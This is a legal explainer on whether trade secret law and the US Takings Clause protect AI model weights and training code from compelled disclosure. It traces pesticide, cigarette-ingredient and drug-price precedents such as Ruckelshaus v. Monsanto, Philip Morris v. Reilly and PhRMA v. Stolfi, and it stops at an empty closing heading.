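# Trade secret protection against mandatory disclosure of AI model weights and training code

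## What is secret in an AI model, and the four ways disclosure can be compelled

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Governments and courts sometimes order companies to reveal trade secrets to protect consumers, supervise a risky industry or give an opponent evidence in a lawsuit. Companies that resist rely on constitutional law, the rules that bind government agencies and, across borders, trade agreements.

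For developers of artificial intelligence (AI), the dispute centres on two assets. Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Training code is the software and settings that a developer uses to prepare data and train the model. Courts have decided few cases about either, so most guidance comes from older disputes over pesticides, cigarettes, medicines, trading algorithms and nuclear reactors.

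### The legal definition

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. The Act uses the definition in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), which covers nearly any kind of business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

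State law uses almost the same wording, taken from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute that a national conference of state law commissioners approved in 1979 and amended in 1985. Most states have adopted a version, with New York the notable exception, according to Sidley Austin lawyers in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The drafters' comments, published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, settle several points that matter for AI. A technique known throughout an industry is not a secret, even if the public has never heard of it; the drafters' example is a metal-casting method familiar across the foundry industry. Proof that a process fails can be a secret, because it would spare a competitor the cost of finding out. Two firms can hold the same secret at once if each developed it independently.

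The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets three requirements for a trade secret: secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to preserve it. The secrecy test applies to information "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". That wording suits model weights, which may be worth billions as a set even though no single number in the file has any value.

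None of these laws stops a government from demanding a secret. They target misappropriation, which includes theft, bribery, espionage, breach of confidentiality, and the use of secrets obtained in these ways. The US statute exempts otherwise lawful activity by federal and state bodies. The EU directive leaves in place EU and national rules that require disclosure to the public or the authorities, and it treats disclosure under those rules as lawful. A company resisting an official demand therefore needs a defence from outside trade secret law, although trade secret law still determines whether the information is a trade secret.

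### What weights and training code consist of

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as "the set of learned parameters that overlay the model architecture". They are stored as ordinary files of numbers, which do nothing until separate "inference software" carries out the arithmetic. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) points out that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software without much trouble. Someone who obtains the files therefore has nearly the whole product.

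A rival who obtained a model's weights could use them immediately. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, describes a competitor who can reuse stolen weights, fine-tune them (train them further for a new purpose) or sell access to them "at negligible marginal cost". The rival pays for the chips and electricity to run the model, but not for the original training run. The rival can also remove the model's safeguards. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which pruning 3% of a model's weights was enough to do this.

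How fast all this could happen depends on the size of the files. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits a second could move them in 1,600 seconds, about 27 minutes. They would also fit on a portable drive, despite the large investment needed to produce them.

Developers have tried to use the size of the weights to protect them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that security staff could detect and block a bulk transfer. At 10 megabits a second, a thousandth of the speed in the example, the same 2 terabytes would take more than 18 days to transfer. The limit was one of more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve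 access to the weights. Courts require much less than this to find that an owner took reasonable measures. The official comment to the Uniform Act says that the law does not demand extreme or unduly expensive precautions, and it gives need-to-know access as an example of a sufficient measure.

According to the Open Source Initiative, training code includes the programs that process and filter the data, the training program with all its settings, the code for validation and testing, and the code that searches for good settings. A rival who obtained all of it still could not run the model, and would need data and a great deal of computing power to train one. But the rival would gain the method, including lessons from failed experiments, and could use it for the next model too.

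Training code is also far smaller than the weights. A million lines at forty characters each come to 40 megabytes, which would cross the same 10-gigabit link in about three hundredths of a second, so limiting outgoing traffic offers little protection. More importantly, people can read code. An engineer who studies a few hundred lines may leave remembering the main idea, which nobody can do with a trillion numbers. Supervised reading can therefore give away much of the code's value, whereas weights lose little of theirs until somebody copies them.

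An AI company's secrets go well beyond model weights and training code, which are the clearest cases and the most expensive to lose. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) counts model architecture, research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability as secrets.

### Why developers rely on secrecy

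Copyright fits model weights badly because US law requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and the method, but the training process sets the billions of individual values. Henderson and Lemley compare the engineers to a user who types a prompt, whom the US Copyright Office generally does not regard as the author of the output. They add that weights are functional, and copyright does not extend to a "method of operation". The best counterargument is that courts already treat literal copying of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, as infringement, and a rival would copy weights just as literally. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code, unlike weights, is a translation of something a programmer wrote. Their reasoning is persuasive, but no court has tested it. According to Chambers, no US decision had squarely established copyright in model weights as of mid-2026.

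EU law adds a separate right for databases, which rewards investment in collecting data. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* explains the difficulty of applying this right to weights. The right requires a systematic or methodical arrangement, and although a simple search can find any value in a parameter file, that value means nothing to the person who finds it. However, the EU's top court has interpreted "database" broadly enough to include a topographical map.

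Patents are no better at protecting the weights themselves, because a bare set of numbers falls outside the categories that US patent law covers. A developer can patent a training technique if it improves the technology in some specific way, and the US patent office has lately become more receptive to such claims. But a patent application normally becomes public after 18 months, and a rival who used the technique inside its own data centre would be hard to catch. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), from the law blog Written Description, weighs these factors and favours secrecy for weights, code and training data, mainly because they are so easy to keep secret.

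Training code written by people does have copyright protection, though how far copyright covers code written by an AI model is a newer problem. Copyright protects the program's text but not its technique, so a rival who read the code could lawfully write a new program that does the same thing. The valuable part of the code therefore also depends on secrecy.

Trade secret law gives no rights against a competitor who makes the same discovery independently or lawfully reverse-engineers a product. In "distillation", for example, a rival trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection once it is public, so an official who publishes one destroys the owner's property.

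Developers who choose to release their model weights give up trade secret protection for them. Once anyone can download the files, the weights are readily ascertainable and no longer a trade secret, regardless of the licence terms. A company can still release the weights of some models and keep others secret. OpenAI, for example, has released the weights of some models but not those of its main ChatGPT models. A company can also publish a model's weights but keep the training code and data secret, as many "open-weight" developers do.

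Publication is hard to undo even when the owner never intended it. After the weights of Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting them. Henderson and Lemley report that the company eventually gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

### Four kinds of compelled disclosure

An official demand can disclose a secret to the public, to one agency, to the other side's lawyers, or to nobody outside the owner's control. The legal consequences depend heavily on which of these applies.

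Public disclosure happens when the law requires a company to publish information or when officials decide to publish it. It reaches every competitor at once and ends the trade secret. So far, legislators have mostly required AI companies to publish descriptions, such as safety plans or summaries of training data, and even these requirements have led to lawsuits, including one by Elon Musk's xAI against California.

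In a submission to a regulator, an agency receives a copy that it must keep confidential. The material is still legally a trade secret, because controlled disclosure under a duty of confidence is compatible with secrecy. But the safety of that copy depends on the agency's security and on what the agency may later decide to do with it. For weights, a single breach at the agency would be as damaging as one at the developer.

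Litigation can force a company to produce its secrets to an opponent, who may well be a direct competitor. Judges use protective orders to limit who may see the material and how. Chambers describes the usual tools: a tier of documents that only the opposing lawyers may read, special procedures for reviewing source code, and filings under seal. Experts now examine weights and training pipelines under such terms too. The recipient is more hostile than a regulator, but the material normally goes to a short list of named people for use in one case, and a judge can punish anyone who breaks the terms.

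Inspection access lets an outsider examine or query something that stays under its owner's control, without receiving a copy. An inspector might read code on the company's premises or test a model through a connection the company monitors. The inspector still learns something, and enough queries could be used for distillation, but the owner can watch for that and cut off the connection.

### The Takings Clause

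The main constitutional limit on compelled disclosure in the United States is the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which allows federal and state governments to take private property for public use only if they pay just compensation. Since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in 1984, the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property for this purpose. Musser (2026) observes in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that patents may not have the same status. If so, trade secrets have stronger constitutional protection than patents, even though they are easier to lose.

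Courts decide in two stages whether a regulation "takes" property. They first apply the per se rules, under which certain acts, such as seizing property, count as takings without any balancing. The per se rule most relevant to secrets is the "total wipeout" rule, which applies when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of the property. An owner can argue that publishing a trade secret does this, but judges have disagreed about whether the rule covers anything other than land.

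If no per se rule applies, courts turn to the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case in which New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The owner lost, in part because it could go on using the station as before. The test has three factors:

- Economic harm: how much of the property's value the measure destroys, compared with what the owner has left.
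- Investment-backed expectations: whether the owner put money in on a reasonable belief, founded on the law or on official promises, that government would not interfere in this way.
- The character of the government's action: whether it resembles an outright appropriation or an ordinary regulation that spreads burdens across an industry.

There is no formula for combining the three factors, so results are hard to predict. For AI developers, the second factor may be the most contested. Hattingh argues that industry expectations are still forming, and that statutes that let companies withhold whatever they call a trade secret could help create the expectation that later blocks a stricter law.

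### Rules for an agency that holds a secret

Once a federal agency has a company's secret in its files, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information qualifies at least where the owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The company does not have to prove that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Closely guarded weights would easily meet that standard.

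Exemption 4 permits an agency to refuse a request but does not require it to, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). The obligation comes from the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. A company cannot sue directly under that Act, but under *Chrysler* it can ask a court to set aside, as contrary to law, an agency's decision to release its information.

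Both protections bind only federal agencies and their staff, while a state regulator is subject to its own state's records law. Neither prevents hacking. The Trade Secrets Act forbids only disclosure that the law does not authorise, so Congress can permit disclosure by statute, and an agency can sometimes do so through a regulation that Congress has empowered it to make. A company whose secret became public that way would have to seek compensation under the Takings Clause.

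## Pesticide data: Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the only case in which the U.S. Supreme Court has decided whether the government took a trade secret, and Musser notes that the Court still cites it with approval. Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the results of its pesticide safety tests to sell its products in the United States. Congress later allowed the agency to use the results for the benefit of Monsanto's competitors and to publish many of them. The outcome depended on what Congress had promised when Monsanto submitted each batch of data.

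### What Monsanto submitted and what the agency could do with it

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a company must register a pesticide before selling it and support its application with research and test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. It was one of a fairly small group of firms that invent active ingredients, the chemicals in a pesticide that kill or control pests. The trial court found that developing a promising candidate typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and that a company might wait 14 to 22 years for any return. The average firm screened 20,000 chemicals for each one it brought to market. Monsanto continued to use the data to develop other products, and guarded it closely because competitors could have used it the same way.

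Monsanto objected to two of the EPA's powers. The first, which the statute calls "consideration", let the agency reuse Monsanto's test data when a rival applied to register a similar product. The rival did not have to run its own tests or see Monsanto's data, so Monsanto could lose its advantage even if the EPA kept the data secret. The second power let the EPA disclose the data to members of the public who asked for it.

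A federal trial judge in Missouri struck down the EPA's powers to reuse and publish pesticide data and ordered the agency to stop using them. The judge wrote that reuse gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". In the judge's view, publication destroyed Monsanto's property and told the public little that it could not already learn from the EPA's approval of the product and its label.

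### Why a trade secret counts as property

The Constitution protects property rights that other law creates, so the U.S. Supreme Court looked first to state law. Missouri courts treated trade secrets as property, and both sides agreed that much of Monsanto's data contained or related to trade secrets. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the Court, added that trade secrets are like other property in that an owner can sell them or put them in a trust, and they pass to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The Court had already protected other intangible interests, such as liens and contracts, and a congressional report on the pesticide law had described companies as having "legal ownership of the data".

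The EPA cited a 1917 opinion in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had called the word property, as applied to trade secrets, "an unanalyzed expression" of a duty of good faith. Blackmun answered that Holmes had not denied the property right and had only considered the question irrelevant to his case. The agency also argued that the federal pesticide scheme overrode whatever rights state law gave Monsanto. Blackmun wrote that this argument "proves too much," because the Takings Clause would protect nothing if Congress could override property rights in this way.

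The Court also reasoned that a trade secret consists of the right to exclude others, and that its value to Monsanto lay in the company's edge over its competitors, so it did not matter that Monsanto could still use its data after publication. In a footnote, the Court concluded from this that if published data reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company has no takings claim for the lost sales, because customers have learned that the product is worth less to them.

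### The three periods

Courts normally weigh all three *Penn Central* factors, but Blackmun found the force of one, reasonable investment-backed expectations, "so overwhelming" that it decided the taking question for much of the data. Because Congress had rewritten the law in 1972 and 1978, he asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each item.

Monsanto had no claim for data submitted before October 22, 1972. The pesticide law barred officials from publishing product formulas but did not cover test data, which left only the Trade Secrets Act to protect it. The Court held that this Act is "not a guarantee of confidentiality to submitters of data", and that a company in a heavily regulated industry should have foreseen that the government might authorise publication. The Act gave even less protection against reuse, because an official who consults one company's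 data while judging another's application does not disclose it.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented on this point. She thought publication of the older data would be a taking, and she wanted the trial court to examine further what Monsanto had expected about reuse. She pointed out that officials had kept such data confidential as a matter of policy and faced criminal penalties under the Trade Secrets Act, while the 1972 provision the majority relied on penalized officials only if they intended to defraud. She also asked why heavy regulation should defeat expectations of secrecy before 1972 but not afterwards, when Congress had just increased it. The majority never really answered her, but its rule is the law, so an agency's general duty under the Trade Secrets Act does not by itself give a company a right to compensation if Congress later decides to publish.

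Monsanto had much stronger protection for data it submitted between October 22, 1972, and September 30, 1978. Companies could mark material as trade secrets when they submitted it. The EPA could not publish material that it agreed was a trade secret, or use it for another applicant without the owner's consent. If the agency disagreed with the marking, the company could go to court before any release. Blackmun held that this "explicit governmental guarantee" created a reasonable expectation, and that breaking the guarantee would be a taking if the company had marked the data, the data met Missouri's definition of a trade secret, and arbitration did not fully compensate for the loss.

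From October 1978 the statute specified how the EPA could use and publish applicants' data, so Monsanto could not claim to have expected more protection for data it submitted from then on.

Congress had withdrawn the 1972 promise by the time of the lawsuit, but it could not do so without paying for data that companies had already submitted in reliance on it. The Court's focus on the date of submission could also work against an owner. In 1975 Congress had extended the protections back to data submitted since January 1970. The Court held that this did not help Monsanto, because a company that submitted data in 1970 could not have relied on a promise that Congress had not yet made.

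### Exclusive use, cost-sharing and arbitration

The 1978 scheme remains, with additions, in the U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides*. For a pesticide with a new active ingredient, the EPA may not use the original company's data to support anyone else's application for ten years after registration, unless the company agrees in writing. Since 1996, companies that register enough minor uses can get up to three more years. After the exclusive period, a rival may rely on the data if it offers to pay, and once fifteen years have passed since the company submitted the data, it may do so without paying.

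If a company submits its tests in January 2020 and the EPA registers the product in January 2022, then until January 2032 rivals need the company's permission to rely on those tests. From then until January 2035, they can rely on the tests without permission but must offer to pay.

If the two companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration. Courts can overturn the award only for fraud, misrepresentation or similar misconduct. An original submitter that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a rival that refuses loses its registration. The EPA does not delay the rival's registration during arbitration.

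Companies kept challenging the arbitration system. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, a lower court told to reconsider a similar case in light of *Monsanto* again declared a key provision unconstitutional. The objection was that Congress had given judges' work to arbitrators whose awards judges could barely review. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985), in an opinion by Justice O'Connor.

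The statute does not pay companies for public disclosure of their data. The U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information* makes test results on a pesticide's safety and environmental effects available to the public even if they contain trade secrets. Manufacturing processes, quality-control processes and the identity of deliberately added inert ingredients stay confidential unless the EPA finds that disclosure is necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. The agency must then normally give the company 30 days' notice, and the company can ask a court to block the release. The EPA also may not knowingly give a company's data to foreign or multinational pesticide producers without the company's consent, and anyone who asks to inspect data must affirm that they are not collecting it for such a producer.

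A US competitor that reads the published tests still cannot use them to register a product without following the rules on permission and payment. The data therefore keeps much of its commercial value after publication, because a competitor needs the EPA's approval to profit from it. A competitor with a copy of a model's weights could profit from them without anyone's approval.

### Compensation instead of an injunction

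Monsanto wanted a court order to stop the EPA from reusing or publishing its data, and the Supreme Court refused one even for the data from 1972 to 1978. The Takings Clause requires the government to pay for property it takes, but not in advance. The Tucker Act of 1887 allows owners to sue the United States for that payment in what is now the Court of Federal Claims. Where they can do so, Blackmun wrote, "Equitable relief is not available to enjoin an alleged taking of private property". He emphasised in a footnote that nothing in the decision prohibited the EPA from reusing or publishing data as the statute allowed.

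Monsanto argued that the forfeiture rule for companies that refuse arbitration showed that Congress had ruled out Tucker Act claims. The Court disagreed, holding that owners had to try arbitration first but could then sue for any shortfall. No arbitrator had yet made an award for Monsanto's data, so its complaints about the arbitration procedure were premature.

The Takings Clause bars the government from taking property for a purely private purpose, even if it pays, and the trial judge had thought that reusing Monsanto's data only helped its rivals. The Supreme Court found a public purpose in Congress's aims of avoiding duplicate research, bringing products to market sooner and increasing competition. The Court left Congress to decide how much data to publish, and observed that published data lets outsiders check the EPA's decisions.

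A right to compensation is weak protection for an owner who wants to keep a secret. The secret may be disclosed before anyone argues about its value, and that value may be hard to prove. The record in *Monsanto* contained no finding about what the data was worth.

### Whether a licence can require a company to give up a secret

Monsanto also argued that the 1978 law made it surrender a constitutional right to get a licence, which lawyers call an unconstitutional condition. Blackmun replied that Monsanto did not dispute the government's power to regulate pesticide sales and knew the terms when it applied. If those terms were "rationally related to a legitimate Government interest", a voluntary submission in return for the advantages of registration "can hardly be called a taking". Monsanto had kept submitting data after 1978, and a company that valued its secrets more than the US market could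 sell only abroad.

It is unclear how far this reasoning extends. If advance notice were always enough to defeat a takings claim, a legislature could obtain any secret by making disclosure a condition of doing business. The Takings Clause would then protect almost as little as it would have under the EPA's argument that federal law overrode state law, which the Court had rejected.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the problem in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute over raisins. To keep the market orderly, a federal programme required growers in some years to give the government part of their crop without payment. The share was 47 percent in 2002–2003 and 30 percent the next year. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. Relying on *Monsanto*, the government argued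 that growers had chosen to enter the raisin market and could plant something else. The Court held that the demand was a per se taking and cancelled the fine and the penalty. The vote was 8–1, according to the George Washington Law Review's *Horne v. Dept. of Agriculture* (2015), although three of the eight wanted to send the case back to settle the remedy.

Chief Justice John Roberts described *Monsanto* as a case in which manufacturers gave up data for a "valuable Government benefit", a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. He wrote that selling produce was not such a benefit: "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." He also cited a 1987 decision that had refused to treat building on one's own land as a government benefit. But the phrase "valuable Government benefit" comes from Blackmun's summary of Monsanto's losing argument. Blackmun himself had relied on notice,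 a rational connection and the long history of pesticide regulation. Roberts's account narrows the precedent by emphasising the danger of the product and the link between that danger and the information demanded.

*Horne*'s effect on demands for information is uncertain. The growers had to hand over raisins and the title to them, and Roberts repeated an earlier warning against using cases about physical takings to decide cases about regulation. A company that submits data keeps its own copy. But under *Monsanto*, the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, so an owner can argue that publication takes as much from it as seizing the raisins took from the growers.

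The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture II* (2015) interprets the decision to mean that government may not make businesses give up constitutional rights in order to engage in interstate commerce. But Roberts limited his answer on conditions to "at least in this case". Musser reports that some scholars think a company has no takings claim unless a statute promised secrecy, while others think that requiring a company to disclose secrets to get a licence is itself unconstitutional. *Monsanto* still favours the government when a product is hazardous and the data concern its hazards, but *Horne* gives the company a much better argument when the product is ordinary or the secrets have little to do with the danger.

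### Suing state and local governments after Knick

Monsanto had sued a federal agency. In 1985 the Supreme Court, drawing partly on *Monsanto*, held that owners with a claim against a local government had to seek compensation in state court before bringing a federal takings case. A 2005 decision made the state court's ruling binding on federal courts, so an owner who lost in state court could not then bring the claim in federal court.

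In *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to remove the requirement that property owners go to state court first. Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres with a small graveyard, and her township had ordered all cemeteries to stay open to the public in daylight. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that an owner has a claim as soon as a government takes property without paying, and can then sue in federal court under Section 1983, the main civil rights statute.

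Roberts also corrected the statement in *Monsanto* that no taking occurs if arbitration fully compensates the owner. He reasoned that the taking still happens and the payment remedies it: "A bank robber might give the loot back, but he still robbed the bank." Congress can still require owners to try arbitration first, as it does for pesticide data, but states cannot impose a similar requirement on a federal claim.

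*Knick* did not make injunctions easier to get. Roberts wrote that courts have no basis to block a taking while the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation, and nearly every state provides one. The main gain for a company whose secrets a city or county has published is therefore direct access to federal court. The gain is smaller against a state, because Section 1983 does not authorise suits against states and sovereign immunity generally shields them from damages claims in federal court. A company can instead seek an injunction against the official who enforces a state disclosure law, but it must then show why compensation afterwards would not be enough, which is easiest when state law provides no way to claim it.

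## Cigarette ingredients and drug prices: two state publication laws with opposite results

From 1978, the pesticide law specified what the EPA could publish. Massachusetts and Oregon instead required companies to report commercial secrets and let officials decide later whether to publish them. In both states, companies sued before officials had published any of the secrets. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, blocked the Massachusetts cigarette law in 2002. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Oregon and California, rejected a similar challenge to Oregon's drug-price law in 2025.

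### What tobacco companies had to report

Judge Juan Torruella described the Massachusetts law in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002). The law, passed in 1996, required any company that sold cigarettes, snuff or chewing tobacco in the state to file a yearly report with the health department. For each brand, the report had to list everything the company added to the tobacco, apart from water and reconstituted tobacco sheet, in descending order of amount. Typical additives were sugars, glycerin, cocoa and licorice.

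The state wanted to study what these additives do when they burn together and whether some of them increase the nicotine a smoker receives. Most were already approved for use in food, but that is weak evidence about the effects of inhaling their smoke. The state also wanted smokers to see the lists.

The health department could publish information from a report only if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health". The state attorney general also had to advise that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. Regulations gave the company 60 days' notice, during which it could withdraw the brand from Massachusetts, change the recipe or file a lawsuit that suspended publication. Until then the department had to keep the lists confidential.

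The companies already gave the federal government one combined list of hundreds of additives, which did not show which company or brand used them. Texas required almost the same brand-by-brand lists as Massachusetts but prohibited officials from publishing trade secrets. The companies complied there without suing, so their main objection was to publication.

Each tobacco company let only a few employees see a full formula, and suppliers shipped ingredients in disguised packages. The companies had analysed each other's cigarettes in the laboratory and identified the chemicals, but could not work out the recipes. They argued that a ranked list of ingredients would probably supply the missing information. Massachusetts did not dispute this, and it accepted that the lists were trade secrets.

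### How the First Circuit judges divided

In 2000, a federal trial judge permanently barred Massachusetts from requiring the companies to disclose ingredients by brand. A divided panel of the First Circuit reversed, and the full court then agreed to rehear the case. Only three judges took part in the rehearing because many had recused themselves. Torruella and Judge Bruce Selya voted for the companies, and Judge Kermit Lipez dissented.

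Massachusetts argued that the companies had no property right to assert against the state. It cited a standard legal treatise, according to which the law may require disclosure of a trade secret to promote a public interest, and its own public records law, which protected trade secrets only when a company submitted them voluntarily and under a promise of confidentiality. Torruella replied that a risk of compelled disclosure affects what an owner can reasonably expect, but the secret is still property. He added that a state that protects trade secrets in general cannot withdraw the protection from one industry.

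Torruella then applied the *Penn Central* test. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly*, he accepted that protecting public health might be a compelling purpose but found the law poorly tailored to it. The gains were speculative, and the loss of the secrets would be enormous.

Massachusetts had also relied on *Monsanto*, in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to make disclosure a condition of a pesticide licence. Torruella distinguished that case because Massachusetts offered the tobacco companies no substantial benefit in return. The state could not make them give up a secret merely to sell a legal product. Chief Justice Roberts read *Monsanto* in much the same way in the raisin case thirteen years later.

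Selya agreed only with the result. Holland & Knight (2004) reports that he thought a single factor could be enough to establish a taking, while Torruella and Lipez both used the three-part test. A student summary, Casebriefs' *Philip Morris Inc v Reilly*, adds that Selya wanted courts to apply per se rules to intellectual property, as they do to land. Under such rules, the health benefits of publication would be irrelevant.

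Torruella and Selya therefore reached the same outcome using different tests, while Lipez used Torruella's test and reached a different outcome. Because no reasoning about the taking had a majority, *Reilly* is a weaker precedent than its result suggests.

Lipez thought judges should rule on each publication separately, because the statute allowed officials to publish some information but did not require them to publish every list. The state's stated plans supported his view. Gregory Connolly, who ran the state's tobacco control programme, said it would disclose only ingredients proven to pose health risks, according to California Healthline's *Federal Appeals Court Overturns Mass. Law Allowing Health Officials To Disclose Ingredients*. But the statute required less than proof, and a later official could have published everything it allowed.

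The companies also won a stronger remedy than Monsanto, which could only seek compensation. The First Circuit upheld an order that barred Massachusetts from demanding brand-specific ingredient lists.

### Oregon's price reports

Oregon's Prescription Drug Price Transparency Act of 2018 (HB 4005) applies to drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply or a shorter course of treatment. If the list price of such a drug rises by 10 percent or more in a calendar year, the manufacturer must file a report with the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services.

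The report must give the drug's sales revenue and profit for the year, the cost of making, marketing and distributing it, any publicly funded research costs, and the ten highest prices paid for it abroad. The manufacturer must also explain the increase. The department's regulations call for a narrative account of "all major financial and nonfinancial factors" behind the decision to raise the price and behind the size of the increase.

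The department must post what it receives on its website, except for trade secrets. Under the public-interest exception, officials can publish a trade secret if they decide that the public interest requires it.

By May 2020, manufacturers had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports. Their trade association, Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), put the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. The department had not published any of them when the Ninth Circuit ruled, and the state's lawyer conceded in court that the lawsuit might have been part of the reason.

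PhRMA sued the department's director in December 2019. It brought a facial challenge, which contested the law as written rather than a particular decision to publish. It asked the court to declare that Oregon would violate the Takings Clause whenever it used the public-interest exception without paying compensation at the same time. PhRMA also argued that requiring the reports violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

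District Judge Michael Mosman ruled for PhRMA on both points in early 2024. He found that all three *Penn Central* factors supported a taking and that Oregon had not shown the reports would reduce drug prices, but he rejected a claim that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act overrode Oregon's law.

### The speech ruling

In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reversed both rulings in an opinion by Judge Lucy Koh, joined by Judge Jennifer Sung. Judge Carlos Bea agreed with the majority on the takings claim but dissented in part on the speech claim.

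The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. Courts generally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, when the government compels a person to express a particular message. Commercial speech, such as advertising, has less protection. Under the intermediate test that Koh applied, a state must show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

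Koh classified the reports as commercial speech because they contain economic information about specific products on sale. She contrasted Oregon's requirement with two California laws that the Ninth Circuit had subjected to strict scrutiny in 2024. One made online businesses assess whether their services might harm children, and the other made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Both required companies to take positions on political questions. Oregon required companies to explain why a price had gone up, and its lawyer said that "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" would be enough.

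Mosman had wanted evidence that the law would lower prices. Koh answered that Oregon had never promised this and aimed instead to give buyers better information for negotiating with manufacturers. The state was itself a major buyer. Its health authority spent more than $1.3 billion on prescription drugs in 2022 for people enrolled in Medicaid and the children's health programme.

Bea accepted that Oregon could require basic facts such as prices, revenue and time on the market. He objected to the parts that he thought revealed pricing strategy, because they compelled companies to give "opinions about and reasons for" their prices. He concluded that this was not commercial speech and that the requirement failed strict scrutiny. Koh replied that sellers often explain price increases to customers, and cited a restaurant menu with a note about an egg surcharge. That example is less convincing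 for a confidential pricing plan, which a company would not share with customers.

Koh also suggested, though she did not need to adopt this broader rule, that courts should not presume strict scrutiny applies to a report to the government unless the report requires a political or ideological statement. PhRMA had stressed that the reports exposed internal decisions, but Koh noted that it had cited no authority for considering confidentiality in First Amendment analysis. A company that mainly fears losing a secret would therefore have to rely on the Takings Clause. The Ninth Circuit has since used *Stolfi* in xAI's case against California over training data summaries.

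### The Penn Central factors in Stolfi

Oregon argued that a court should not hear the takings claim because the department had never used the exception. Koh disagreed because the state had not ruled out using it, and a single decision by the department would make publication mandatory. But suing so early made PhRMA's case harder to win, because it had to show that every use of the exception would be a taking, whatever the secret and the reason for publishing it.

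PhRMA first argued for a per se taking under the "total wipeout" rule, which comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a case about beachfront land. Koh gave three reasons for refusing:

- The Supreme Court had used the *Penn Central* factors in *Monsanto*.
- The *Lucas* opinion itself distinguished land from personal property, whose owners should know that new regulation might make it worthless.
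- Even if the rule covered trade secrets, PhRMA had not shown that every publication would remove all of a secret's value.

She then held that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported PhRMA, even assuming a company can bring a facial challenge under that test.

**Economic harm.** Koh expected the damage to vary with the secret and with how much of it the department released. A competitor would learn very little from a note that supply costs had risen, but might learn a lot from a detailed breakdown of production costs. The claim against every publication failed because the harm varies, though a manufacturer is still free to prove serious harm from a particular one.

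**Investment-backed expectations.** HB 4005 takes its definition of a trade secret from Oregon's public records law, which exempts trade secrets from disclosure only conditionally. Bea explained his vote by reasoning that Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so drug makers could not reasonably have expected absolute protection. PhRMA has since challenged the broader proposition that companies in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations of keeping their trade secrets. That proposition could defeat claims even by companies that, unlike the drug makers in Oregon's case, had no statutory warning that their secrets might be disclosed.

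The character of the government's action did not help PhRMA either. In her speech ruling, Koh described the law as Oregon's attempt to correct an imbalance of information between drug makers and buyers, which looks more like ordinary market regulation than an appropriation. PhRMA's best reply is that publication also gives the secret to competitors, who do not need it to negotiate a fair price.

### Why the results differed

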